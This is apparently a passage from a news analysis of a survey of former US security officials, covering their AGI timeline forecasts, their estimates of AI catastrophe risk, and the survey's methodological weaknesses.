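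The respondents, who ranged from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, answered 70 questions. Their median best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050. Sixty-one percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

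The 61% are people whose estimate of the danger met or exceeded the most danger they would accept, which isn't the same as wanting to give up the lead. If the same people answered both questions about the same kind of catastrophe, at least a third of the 61% put the chance below 5%, and even that reached their limit. Many people in a group that might be expected to care most about beating China apparently set a low limit on the risk they would take to do it.

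The survey has weaknesses. The institute's announcement gives the sizes of three specialist groups (42, 42 and 25 people) but not the total number of respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the work, though the Forecasting Research Institute helped run it. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. On the other hand, the survey closed before the summer's hacking incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure they would have influenced the answers.
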